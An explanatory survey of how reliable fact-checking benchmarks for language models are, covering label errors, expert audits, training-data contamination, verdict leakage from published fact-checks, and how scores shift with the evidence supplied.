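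Part of this change probably comes from the method. A label could change only if at least one of the four large models had given a different answer, and nobody reviewed the labels that only MiniCheck contradicted. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but other large models may tend to give the same answers. The same selection helps explain the very low scores in the last column, where guessing would give about 50. For every ambiguous item, a large model's answer had differed from the label, so other large models' answers were likely to differ from it too.

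### Experts who side with the model

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested how reliable expert labels are. They had PhD students check claims in AI-written research reports on the students' own specialisms. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among these, including 120 they had altered to introduce an error. Working alone, the experts judged about 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, so they missed at least 33 of the planted errors. An expert who rejected every hidden claim would have scored 84%.

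The experts then reviewed the verdicts and reasons of three AI agents, one after another, knowing that the agents could be wrong. The experts' accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first agent, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third. In the first round, they corrected their own mistake on 22% of the hidden claims after seeing a correct agent, and an incorrect agent misled them on 3%. These reports are unusually hard to check, since a single claim can take hours, so the result may not apply to a politician's statement about unemployment.

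Huang and colleagues also ran their checking agent, DeepFact-Eval, on three older benchmarks and had people re-judge items on which it disagreed with the gold label:

| Benchmark | Items | Disputed | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 188 | 29 | In 12 cases the benchmark's own evidence did not support its label. Of the other 17, experts sided with the label in 6 and the agent in 4, and could not settle 7. |
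| ExpertQA | 200 | 90 | 14 were not checkable claims. Experts re-judged 30 of the others and sided with the agent in 28. |
| Factcheck-Bench | 200 | 36 | The researchers themselves put 32 down to unclear claims or doubtful labels. |

One of the 12 SciFact cases is the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The benchmark labels the claim as supported, but the evidence supports a narrower one. The study behind the label found no convincing link between common variants of the gene and the disease. However, carriers of one rare mutation had about twice the odds of the disease, a result just short of statistical significance.

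The ExpertQA result is the most striking but also one of the less reliable, because the experts could use search engines and language models, which may have led them to the agent's answer even though they did not see the label or the agent's verdict. The SciFact experts compared the evidence for the label with the evidence for the agent's verdict, without knowing which was which, and sided with the label slightly more often.

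All three audits also reviewed only items where the agent and the label disagreed. On SciFact, Huang and colleagues estimate that the agent's accuracy rises from 84.6% to 94.7% after the audit. The audit could not have lowered this score, because nobody reviewed the 159 items where the agent agreed with the label, and any that both got wrong still count as correct. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated audits of this kind could gradually fit the labels to the agent's habits, and they plan a new expert review whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

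Models' disagreement with a label is not always good evidence that the label is wrong. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) used an automated checker with web search to review 998 cybersecurity labels that most models had disputed. The checker confirmed 238 errors and found 653 labels correct. Also checking a random sample of undisputed labels would give a fairer estimate of the error rate in the whole set.

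### Where careful people still disagree

The line between "refuted" and NEI is hard to draw when the evidence is a missing record. Suppose someone claims that the mayor of Marlow Bay met a developer on 3 March, and the mayor's official diary shows no such meeting. One annotator may answer "refuted" and another NEI, because mayors can meet people without recording it. A missing record refutes a claim only if the record would have to exist if the claim were true. This is why a missing filing was good evidence against the claim about JPMorgan's silver losses. Markowitz and colleagues had the same difficulty when the four of them re-checked ten statements. They were unanimous on eight. On the other two, three answered "false", and the fourth also believed the statement was false but thought the evidence too ambiguous to say so.

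To use the label "conflicting evidence", annotators must judge how much conflict is enough. SciFact includes the claim that ADHD drugs do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, and labels it as supported. According to *DeepFact*, more recent studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. An annotator might decide that the newer studies refute the claim or that the evidence conflicts. Keeping the original label would also be reasonable, because the newer studies cover a wider range of illnesses than the claim does.

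Claims that are true but misleading get different labels in different benchmarks. Suppose Marlow Bay did cut its library budget by £900,000, but only because it moved the cost of the library building to another department. A claim that mentions only the cut would be "supported" in FEVER, which just requires the claim to match the evidence. It would probably be "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" in AVeriTeC and "half true" at PolitiFact, which Saju and colleagues would convert to "false". Each label is correct under its own rules, so a model needs to know those rules to give the expected answer.

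Fact-checkers often disagree over neighbouring steps on a rating scale, but most of the disagreements are small. When Markowitz and colleagues compared the Post's ratings with PolitiFact's, the ratings differed by two steps for only six statements. Glenn Kessler, who ran the Post's Fact Checker, told Poynter that the line between two and three Pinocchios is "fuzzy". Lim divided the scale at that line.

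### What label errors do to a score

Suppose a benchmark has two labels, 6.7% of its gold labels are wrong at random, and a model's mistakes are unrelated to those errors. The program marks a verdict correct if the model and the label are both right or both wrong:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

Here a is the model's true accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels. For a model with a true accuracy of 95%, the formula gives 0.95 × 0.933 + 0.05 × 0.067, or about 89.0%.

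| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of marked mistakes that are label errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 67.3% | 14% |
| 95% | 89.0% | 58% |
| 97% | 90.7% | 70% |
| 100% | 93.3% | 100% |

Label errors make up a larger share of a better model's apparent mistakes, so reviewers are likely to side with a good model on many disputed items, even if the benchmark has no more label errors than others.

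Label errors shrink the gap between the 95% and 97% models from two points to 1.7, which is hard to detect. With 500 items, sampling error alone is about 2.6 points either way for each score. Testing both models on the same items helps a little, because only the items on which they differ affect the gap. If their mistakes are independent, they differ on about 38 items, and the margin of error on the gap is about 2.4 points. For the margin to be as small as the gap, the benchmark would need about 740 items with perfect labels, or about 980 with the current labels.

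Random labelling errors reduce the differences between models without favouring any of them, but errors that follow a pattern can reverse a ranking. If the 95% model makes all its mistakes on mislabelled items, perhaps because it learned from the same faulty sources that the labellers used, it gets credit for all those mistakes and loses points only on the other 1.7% of items with wrong labels. It then scores 98.3%, well above the better model's 90.7%. This is an extreme case, but some overlap between a model's mistakes and the wrong labels is likely if the model has learned from the articles that supplied the labels.

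Errors can also fall mainly on one label. Seo and colleagues audited news summaries from one dataset, AggreFact-CNN, and changed at least 15 of the 47 "not attributable" labels to "attributable". Those errors would have raised the score of a model that readily answered "not attributable".

### What benchmark makers can do about it

Adjudication, which means having people discuss or re-judge the items they disagree on, works well for correcting careless mistakes. Seo and colleagues' two readers disagreed about a model's reasoning in 106 cases where neither saw anything debatable, and they revised 65 of these after a second look. Adjudication works less well when the second annotator defers to the first, as Huang and colleagues noticed in a pilot where the second came from a slightly different specialism. It also takes a lot of expert time, though less than the first round of labelling. *DeepFact*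 took over 400 expert-hours, and its three review rounds accounted for about a third of the expert time on its test set.

Recording the reasons for each label makes it easier to correct later. SciFact stores the sentences behind its labels, so reviewers could see that 12 labels did not follow from those sentences. Huang and colleagues found many disputes in ExpertQA and Factcheck-Bench hard to settle because those datasets don't give reasons for their labels. With a written reason, reviewers could also see whether the annotator had treated a missing diary entry as evidence.

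Another option is to keep all the annotators' verdicts rather than choose one. Seo and colleagues call for more testing on ambiguous items and point to *AmbiFC* (2024), a dataset of ambiguous claims with evidence, as a useful reference. Suppose six of ten annotators label the claim about the mayor "refuted" and four label it NEI. The "soft label" is 60% refuted and 40% NEI, and a program can score a model by adding up the squared differences between its stated probabilities and the soft label. A model that gives 60% and 40% has an error of 0. One that gives "refuted" 100% has an error of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, and one that gives NEI 100% has an error of 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. Scoring against the majority label alone would count the second model as fully correct and the third as wrong.

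Soft labels need many annotators, since a three-to-two split could easily have gone the other way. They also don't distinguish real ambiguity from carelessness. If most annotators miss the same planted error, as the experts in *DeepFact* may sometimes have done, the soft label will give the wrong answer a high probability.

Partial credit suits rating scales, where one step off is a small mistake, but it rewards models that stay near the middle. For example, a scoring rule for PolitiFact's six-step scale might deduct a fifth of a point for each step between a model's answer and the gold label. If all six ratings are equally common, a program that always answers "half true" would average 0.70 out of 1. NEI ("not enough information") has no natural place on such a scale, because a lack of evidence doesn't make a claim half true.

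The simplest remedy is to remove ambiguous items, as AVeriTeC and VeriTaS do when their raters cannot agree on a claim. This makes comparisons between models cleaner, but it also makes the benchmarks less like real debates, because the statements people argue about are often ambiguous, partly true or missing context.

Seo and colleagues kept their ambiguous items in a separate set. On these items, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with each other 69% of the time, compared with 85% on the clear ones. Accuracy against the ambiguous set's original labels is weak evidence of which model is better. A more useful test would be whether a model identifies both readings of a statement and gives a verdict for each.

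## Is the model checking the claim or recalling a published answer?

Most benchmark claims are old, and someone had usually published the answer before the test began. A model can therefore reach the correct verdict without checking anything, in three ways:

- Contamination: the claims or their answers were in its training data, and it remembers them.
- Verdict leakage: a search, or the evidence supplied with the test, includes a fact-check that states the verdict.
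- Later evidence: it reads reports that did not exist when the claim first spread.

*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) illustrates the last of these with the theory that scientists made the COVID-19 virus in a lab. Facebook was deleting posts that said so in April 2020, on the grounds that the theory was false. By May 2021 the evidence had changed and more people were taking the idea seriously, so Facebook stopped deleting them.

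Recalling a published fact-check works well when someone asks a chatbot about an old rumour. But a high score obtained this way is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new one.

### Many false claims have nothing to contradict them

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych argue in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) that benchmarks misrepresent how people refute false claims. A system built for FEVER looks for a text that contradicts the claim. This works for "Telemundo is an English-language television network", because descriptions of Telemundo mention that it broadcasts in Spanish. It works badly for the viral claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Nobody had a reason to write that vaccine production would not kill sharks, so no reliable source contradicted the claim before fact-checkers looked into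 it.

The shark claim assumed that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by identifying this assumption and showing that it was false. But a page about squalene is evidence against the claim only if the reader knows that the claim depends on squalene. Glockner and colleagues call the assurance that evidence concerns the claimant's actual reason for making the claim the "source guarantee". A system that searches only for texts resembling the claim cannot provide that assurance.

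To see how common such cases are, they read PolitiFact's and Snopes's articles on 100 false claims. They set aside 25 that involved manipulated images, scam pages and the like, and sorted the rest by the main method of refutation:

| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Showed that the reasoning or source behind it did not support it | 35 |
| Found evidence that contradicts it directly | 20 |
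| Traced it to a source that is not credible, such as satire | 14 |
| Found no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 |
| Relied on experts' statements | 1 |

Only about a quarter of the articles fit the pattern that benchmarks assume. Many articles use several methods, so identifying the main one takes some judgement, but the gap is too wide for a few doubtful cases to change the finding.

A published fact-check supplies counter-evidence that was missing before, and benchmark makers can easily collect it by accident. Glockner and colleagues surveyed 16 datasets, ten of which contained real misinformation. None of those ten had evidence that was both sufficient to settle the claims and free of leaks from fact-checks. They looked most closely at MultiFC, a 2019 dataset whose makers gathered evidence with Google. A program that searched for fact-checkers' web addresses and telltale phrases found leaked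 evidence for 69.7% of the dataset's 16,244 false claims. When the researchers read the evidence for 100 of the remaining claims, they found leaks for 32 of them.

They then trained BERT to predict PolitiFact's rating from the evidence alone, without the claim. It was right 59% of the time when the evidence contained a detected leak and 23% of the time when it did not. Adding the claim barely changed either figure, because the model had learned to find the published rating in the evidence.

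The argument applies best to the systems of 2022, which mostly compared a claim with passages about the same subject. A current chatbot with web search can look up where the shark story came from and what the vaccines contain. But if it can also open PolitiFact's article during a test, the result won't show whether it did this research or repeated PolitiFact's verdict.

### Looking for signs of memory

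Companies seldom publish their training data, so researchers look for indirect signs of contamination. One sign is that scores fall on claims newer than the training data, as Rothermel and colleagues found on VeriTaS. Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, found the same pattern on 3,212 claims from Snopes. Without search, GPT-4o was almost perfect on older claims but clearly worse on those near or after its cutoff at the end of 2023. Adding Google results largely restored its performance, though those results could have included the published verdict. On PolitiFact's claims, scores kept rising after the cutoff, apparently because recent false claims were more sensational and speculative and therefore took less factual knowledge to spot.

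Lu and Setiawan gave 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without evidence to Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, first as written and then with people, places, dates and other names replaced by placeholders. Accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, but the share of true claims it labelled true fell from 42% to 13%, while it caught more of the false ones. The model answered "false" more often, which barely lowered its accuracy because two thirds of the claims are false.

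One of the true claims was "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19". With the names hidden, the model's probability for "true" dropped from 1.00 to 0.00. However, the masking software had mistaken COVID-19 for a person's name, so the masked claim was only that some country had developed a vaccine against some person, which nobody could check.

Lu and Setiawan repeated the test with GPT-2-XL to see whether Qwen's accuracy dropped because masking blocked its memory or because masking removed useful information. GPT-2-XL's training data ends in 2017, before almost all of the claims. Masking raised the share of true claims it recognised from 39% to 69%, so they attribute most of Qwen's drop to remembered outcomes. But GPT-2-XL was only 61% accurate before masking, worse than always answering "false", so it had little skill to lose. The remembered outcomes may also be ordinary knowledge,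 such as news about Russia's vaccine, which is useful for checking claims. This experiment cannot distinguish that knowledge from memory of a fact-check or AVeriTeC's label.

### Fifteen models and PolitiFact's own ratings

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a published verdict can raise a score. It tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, all from 2024 or early 2025. The main comparison uses 6,137 claims that PolitiFact checked between 2007 and October 2024. For each claim, the models had to pick the correct PolitiFact rating out of six or answer "not enough information" (NEI).

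They did this with the claim and its speaker alone, in some cases with built-in web search, and with summaries of PolitiFact articles. These are some of the macro-F1 scores:

| Model | Closed-book | With web search | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | not tested | 0.89 |
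| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 |

In closed-book tests, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, compared with about 0.16 for random guessing among the six ratings. Reasoning models scored 0.06 higher on average. Search greatly improved the GPT models' scores but didn't improve Gemini's, perhaps because Gemini rarely retrieved anything useful. It gave a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers. GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers, so at least some of its improvement probably came from verdict leakage.

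With summaries, the best standard model reached 0.90, and GPT-4o reached 0.92 when it had both summaries and search. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The database covered every claim in the test, and the right summary was among the six retrieved for 98% of them, so the task was mostly to find the matching summary and copy its rating. The paper doesn't include either of two useful comparisons, a program that always copies the top result's rating or the same test with the ratings removed. Stanford's summary for the public, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, credits the improvement to "high-quality, curated evidence" without mentioning that the evidence included the answer.

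DeVerna and colleagues' design is reasonable because they want to know how to build a reliable tool, and they conclude that models mainly lack access to the right information. People do repeat claims that PolitiFact has already checked, and a tool that finds the existing article is more dependable than one that starts again. Glockner and colleagues also consider it valuable to match new posts to old fact-checks. The 0.90 is a fair estimate of how well such a tool would reproduce PolitiFact's ratings when the article exists. It doesn't apply to claims too new to have been checked, and DeVerna and colleagues warn that performance on breaking news may be worse.

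Models also had trouble copying a published answer. Llama 3.2 3B scored only 0.38, although the text it was given usually included the answer. Even GPT-4o with search and summaries identified only 64% of the "pants on fire" claims, though retrieval also failed more often for those.

### How much does later evidence help?

AVeriTeC's annotators were supposed to use only pages published before the claim. Lu and Setiawan looked for the publication dates of the pages behind 5,565 of the annotators' answers and found a reasonably trustworthy date for 2,232. Of those dates, 419 (19%) were later than the claim. Nobody checked a sample of the dates by hand, so some may be wrong.

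They then asked Qwen3-14B for verdicts on 2,513 claims, giving it up to five pieces of evidence for each. It was 78.2% accurate with only evidence they could date to before the claim, and 84.4% accurate when they also allowed later and undated evidence. The 6.3-point gap (before rounding) overstates the benefit of hindsight. For 54% of the claims, they could not date any evidence to before the claim, so the model had no evidence in the stricter condition. The gap was 9.0 points for those claims and 3.1 for the rest. Even 3.1 points is an upper limit on the benefit, because the stricter condition also excluded pages that were published before the claim but whose dates they couldn't recover.

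Whether later evidence is a flaw depends on what the test is for. *RAEGNet* (2026) describes a fake-news detector for checking stories after the fact. The detector accepts facts published later as legitimate evidence, but removes copies of the story being checked and pages that give away the verdict, such as fact-checks. Allowing later evidence makes sense for a historian or someone asking about last year's rumour, but would be misleading for a platform that has to decide within hours whether to label a post.

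### LiveFact: the same claim at three dates

If the evidence stops at a certain date, the gold label may have to change too. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this idea, with 4,392 claims about 737 world news events from November 2025. o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, wrote the claims, and the researchers reviewed each one at least three times. About a third are real, a third are fake, and a third are "ambiguous", meaning that nobody can settle them from the reporting. An example is a confident statement about a politician's private motives. The evidence is a list of headlines with their sources and times, cut off three days before the event's headline date, on that date, or three days after it.

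One real claim, about an event dated 19 November, is that space debris had damaged a Chinese return capsule. Three astronauts were stranded on the space station, and Beijing was preparing to launch an uncrewed spacecraft on 25 November to bring them home. Suppose that the headlines up to 16 November mention the debris but no rescue launch. The two scoring modes would then use these gold labels:

| Headlines up to | Classification mode | Inference mode |
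|---|---|---|
| 16 November | real | ambiguous |
| 19 November | real | real |
| 22 November | real | real |

In classification mode, the correct answer is always the final verdict, while in inference mode it is the verdict that a careful person could reach from the headlines so far. A model that answers "ambiguous" on 16 November and "real" on the later dates gets one answer wrong in classification mode and none in inference mode. A model that answers "real" every time gets none wrong in classification mode and one in inference mode.

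In inference mode, "ambiguous" is the right answer for 3,698 of the 4,392 claims (84%) at the earliest date. A model can therefore look wise just by being cautious. The last row below is a program that always answers "ambiguous":

| Model | Classification accuracy, 3 days before | Inference accuracy, 3 days before | Inference macro-F1, 3 days before | Inference accuracy, 3 days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
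| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 48% | 81% | 0.64 | 77% |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 52% | 67% | 0.54 | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 45% | 83% | 0.61 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 41% | 79% | 0.60 | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 45% | 24% | 0.34 | 69% |
| Always "ambiguous" | 34% | 84% | 0.30 | 34% |

None of the 18 models in the main comparison beat the program's 84%. Macro-F1 is more informative here because it also depends on finding the few claims that the early headlines do settle, and GPT-5.2 scored highest on it. Llama 3.3 70B kept giving definite verdicts on little evidence. Xu and colleagues single out Llama 3.1 8B as aware of uncertainty because its accuracy rose by 38 points between the two modes. But it was right about only half the claims once the evidence had arrived, so some of that rise probably reflects a general tendency to answer "ambiguous".

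Qwen3-235B had the highest average across all 12 measures (72.4), ahead of GPT-5.1 (72.0) and GPT-5.2 (71.5). Xu and colleagues point out that two of these measures, the classification scores at the earliest date, mostly reward guessing. Without those two, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.2 tie at 76.8.

GPT-5.2 rarely accepted a falsehood. Of the 1,390 claims labelled fake on the day of the event, it called 3 real and 147 ambiguous, and gave no answer for 83. Xu and colleagues regard the "ambiguous" answers as excessive caution. One example is a claim that a US diplomat privately demanded that Israel free exactly 200 Palestinian prisoners. They say the evidence rules this out, but headlines can rarely show that a private demand did not happen. Their instructions to o4-mini also allowed fake claims that only added invented details. Some of the answers counted as GPT-5.2's errors may therefore be correct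 verdicts of "not enough information" (NEI).

LiveFact also includes a test for memorisation. Another model replaces the names in the claim and the evidence with invented ones ("Trump" becomes "Wannetta"), and the tested model judges both versions. If it reasons from the evidence, the change should make little difference. The result is a single number:

contamination factor = (original score − score with swapped names) × (share of verdicts that change) × 100

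To validate it, Xu and colleagues contaminated three small open models by training them on the benchmark's answers. The contaminated Qwen3-30B was 99.9% accurate on the original claims three days after the event, and 84.8% accurate when the names were swapped. Averaged over all the measures, its score fell by 15.2 points and 34% of its verdicts changed, so the factor is 0.152 × 0.34 × 100, or about 5.2. For the clean version, they report a fall of 4.9 points, 1.5% of verdicts changed and a factor of 0.08.

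The 1.5% figure for changed verdicts is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. The clean model's accuracy differed between the two versions by about eight points on average, so at least about 8% of its verdicts must have changed. At 8%, the factor would be about 0.4, still far below 5.2, so the test detects heavy contamination. It might miss milder cases. If a model's verdicts change often but as many become right as become wrong, the score stays the same and the factor is zero.

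### What the remedies cost

Fresh claims are the most direct protection against contamination, but only until newer models are trained on them. GPT-5.2's training data ends in August 2025, before LiveFact's first events, while later models may have been trained on news from November 2025. Xu and colleagues therefore plan monthly updates, and eight open models performed similarly on the December 2025 set. Each update requires expert review, and each month's scores are based on different claims.

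Using a fresh claim from a fact-checker's site doesn't prevent verdict leakage either, because a search can find the new article. Chen and colleagues avoided this by having GPT-4o insert errors into NBC News stories from March 2024 and repeatedly revise each one to get past a detector, so no fact-check of these versions existed. When GPT-4o could search Google, its chance of rating a true story as more plausible than a false one fell from 93% for the first versions of the false stories to 86% for the last. People using Google judged 99% of a sample of 100 correctly, so the errors could be found. The drawback is that nobody had spread these falsehoods.

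Blocking fact-checking sites is easy but incomplete, because other sites repeat the verdicts. In MultiFC, blocking the fact-checkers' addresses alone would have missed at least 2,268 of the 11,267 claims with detected leaks. In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025), Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues also discarded search results containing words such as "debunk". This left 667 of their 17,856 PolitiFact claims without any evidence, yet search still improved the results of all the Llama 3 models they tested. Stricter blocking removes more good evidence along with the verdicts, and makes the test less representative of a chatbot that can read everything. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) recommends publishing each agent's searches and the pages it opened, so that readers could see which correct verdicts followed a visit to a fact-check.

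It is hard to limit a live web search to evidence that predates the claim. *ClaimCheck* restricts its searches to pages published before the claim. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025), which introduced the QuanTemp++ dataset, blocked over 150 fact-checking domains and used a search engine's "before" filter. Lu and Setiawan found that only 4% of the QuanTemp++ evidence was later than the claim, and that later evidence made almost no difference to accuracy. But they took most of the dates from web addresses and search results, which do not show whether the page was updated later.

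El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* that such updates are common. For each of 393 forecasting questions, they searched for pages older than the question and retrieved about 100. A third of the pages from Google contained later information, and for 41% of the questions at least one page gave the answer outright. One was a 2016 article about North Korea with a "related articles" box that mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. A fact-checking system that reads only ten pages would encounter fewer leaks per claim. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using saved copies of the web from the right date, but someone has to collect these in advance, and they will never include everything.

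Changing the names prevents the model from using its background knowledge as well as its memory of the answers. A reader who knows what office Trump holds can sometimes tell that a story about him is implausible, but that knowledge doesn't help when the story calls him Wannetta. Swapping names also made the clean Qwen3-30B more cautious, which raised its inference accuracy three days before the event from 65% to 82%. The method works only with supplied evidence, because a web search for an invented politician finds nothing.

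## Do scores carry over to other evidence, subjects and contexts?

Scores often fail to carry over. The best system on one benchmark can do no better than guessing on another, and a model's score on the same claims can rise or fall by twenty points when researchers change the evidence it reads. Even the text around a claim can change the model's verdict.

### Four benchmarks under one protocol

Usmanova and colleagues tested a range of systems on AVeriTeC, SciFact, CLIMATE-FEVER and ClimateCheck, splitting the data, prompting the language models and calculating the scores the same way each time. SciFact pairs experts' claims with abstracts of biomedical papers. *CLIMATE-FEVER* (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and Bulian, 2020) pairs climate claims from the internet with sentences from Wikipedia, and ClimateCheck pairs climate claims from social media with scientific abstracts.

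The simplest systems see only the claim: a classifier that weighs its words, and small models such as Longformer (2020), which the researchers trained on each benchmark. They also tested two Llama 3.1 models from 2024 and the top two entries in a 2025 AVeriTeC competition, AIC CTU (the winner) and SANCTUARY (the runner-up). The competition allowed only open models on modest hardware, so stronger systems exist. These are some of the macro-F1 scores:

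| System | Evidence | SciFact | AVeriTeC | Climate-FEVER | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | none | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Word-weighing classifier | none | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Longformer | none | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | none | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | retrieved | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| SANCTUARY | retrieved | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
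| AIC CTU | retrieved | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

SANCTUARY's score drops from 0.70 on SciFact to 0.31 on ClimateCheck, slightly below the score from guessing. The change of subject may contribute, but another possible reason is that relevant abstracts are harder to find in ClimateCheck. It has 394,269 abstracts to search, 76 times as many as SciFact, and its claims share fewer words with the abstracts. SANCTUARY's first five search results included 65% of the relevant abstracts for SciFact but only 12% for ClimateCheck.

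The size of the drop is also uncertain. The paper gives SANCTUARY an overall F1 of 0.31 on ClimateCheck, but its F1 scores for the individual labels (0.71, 0.45 and 0.37) average 0.51. Llama 3.1 70B with evidence has a similar discrepancy, with an overall score of 0.32 and a label average of 0.50. If the higher figures are right, SANCTUARY's drop is about half as large, though it still scores below the word-weighing classifier.

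The ranking can also change within a single benchmark, depending on the measure. On AVeriTeC's official score, which requires matching evidence, AIC CTU beats SANCTUARY by 0.54 to 0.22, but SANCTUARY gives more correct verdicts, 71% against 61%.

Results within ClimateCheck are better evidence that a claim's subject affects scores. *ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) compared how well two systems recognised that an abstract refutes a claim, across types of claim. The systems did best on claims that the effects of climate change are not bad, and worst on claims that climate solutions won't work or that climate science is unreliable, although they found relevant abstracts about equally often for every type. An abstract can contradict a claim about sea level, but someone who distrusts scientists has no reason to accept an abstract as evidence that scientists are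 trustworthy.

All four benchmarks use text as evidence. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 80 databases, where checking a claim can mean combining millions of records. A model cannot read that much, so it has to write programs that query the data. More than half of the 30 models tested scored below 55%, and many had trouble withholding a verdict when the data could not show whether a claim was true.

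### Predicting the label without any evidence

The word-weighing classifier, a baseline that sees only the claim, beat random guessing by 27 points of macro-F1 on ClimateCheck and by 7 to 15 points on the other three benchmarks.

The wording of FEVER's claims gives clues to their labels. For example, if annotators often make a sentence false by adding "did not", a classifier can learn to associate those words with "refuted". *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, trained on FEVER's claims alone, was 61.5% accurate, where guessing would give about 33%. With evidence it reached 88.9%. On two sets of real-world claims, MultiFC and LIAR-Plus, it did better with the claim alone than with the accompanying text.

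*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) proposed testing each claim twice, once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so that the claim's wording gives no clue to the answer. Models trained on FEVER did worse on this version of the test.

Evidence can also reveal the correct label. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, found that models trained on political fact-checks usually did best when they were given the evidence without the claim. Leaked verdicts, like those Glockner and colleagues found in MultiFC, may partly explain this.

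Each ClimateCheck label applies to a claim and an abstract together, so the same claim can be "supported" by one abstract and "not enough information" (NEI) with another. Even the enlarged 2026 version has only 958 different claims, in 4,927 pairs, so the 3,199 "claims" that Usmanova and colleagues count are probably pairs. Their 7,675 Climate-FEVER "claims" are certainly pairs, since that set has 1,535 claims with five sentences each. If they split the data by pair, the same claim could appear in both the training and the test data. The classifier might then have learned a claim's usual label rather than clues in the wording.

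Labelling by pair could also penalise systems that do their own searching. A system that finds a different abstract from the annotators' can judge it correctly and still not match the gold label. ClimateCheck's 2026 competition scored verdicts only on pairs that annotators had labelled. The best entry used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, without training it on the data. Its F1, averaged so that common labels count more, was 0.74, compared with 0.68 for a trained classifier. This suggests that language models can do well on these claims when they are scored only on labelled pairs.

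### The same model with better and worse evidence

To isolate the effect of evidence, Usmanova and colleagues gave each Llama model the same claims and prompt with and without retrieved evidence. In a second test, they replaced the retrieved evidence with gold evidence. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model and change | AVeriTeC | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | ClimateCheck |
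|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, from none to retrieved | +22 | 0 | +4 | −24 |
| 70B, from none to retrieved | +7 | 0 | +20 | −19 |
| 8B, from retrieved to gold | +16 | +19 | +20 | +14 |
| 70B, from retrieved to gold | +14 | +18 | +22 | +15 |

Retrieved evidence helped both models on AVeriTeC and hurt both on ClimateCheck, though the 70B model's loss there is doubtful because of the discrepancy in its scores. The 70B model's 20-point gain on Climate-FEVER is less impressive because, without evidence, it called more than 85% of the claims refuted and was only 24% accurate.

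Gold evidence added 14 to 22 points everywhere, and Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. This fits three of the benchmarks better than it fits ClimateCheck. Adding 14 points to the 8B model's 28% there gives about 42%, still well below the 53% it scored with no evidence at all. (This is a rough sum, since the two tests used slightly different search methods.)

Llama 3.1 is an old model, so they repeated the test on small samples with Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026:

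| Evidence for Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 69% |
| One search | 38% | 60% |
| A second search if requested | 48% | 56% |
| Gold | 87% | 71% |

Gold evidence led to only four more correctly judged claims than no evidence on AVeriTeC, and one more on ClimateCheck. Most of the 49-point range on AVeriTeC therefore comes from poor search results lowering scores. The 81% may also partly reflect memory, since these claims are old.

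The prompt may explain why the model changed so many correct verdicts after reading three unhelpful passages. It defines NEI as evidence that is "insufficient to decide", so a model that follows this definition should answer NEI when the passages are irrelevant, even if it would have given the correct verdict without them. The scoring program will then usually mark it wrong. Usmanova and colleagues report that the language models' main fault on the scientific and informal claims was giving too many NEI verdicts, but they do not break down Opus's mistakes by label, so it is unclear how much of the fall this explains. A chatbot that is free to combine search results with what it learned in training might lose much less.

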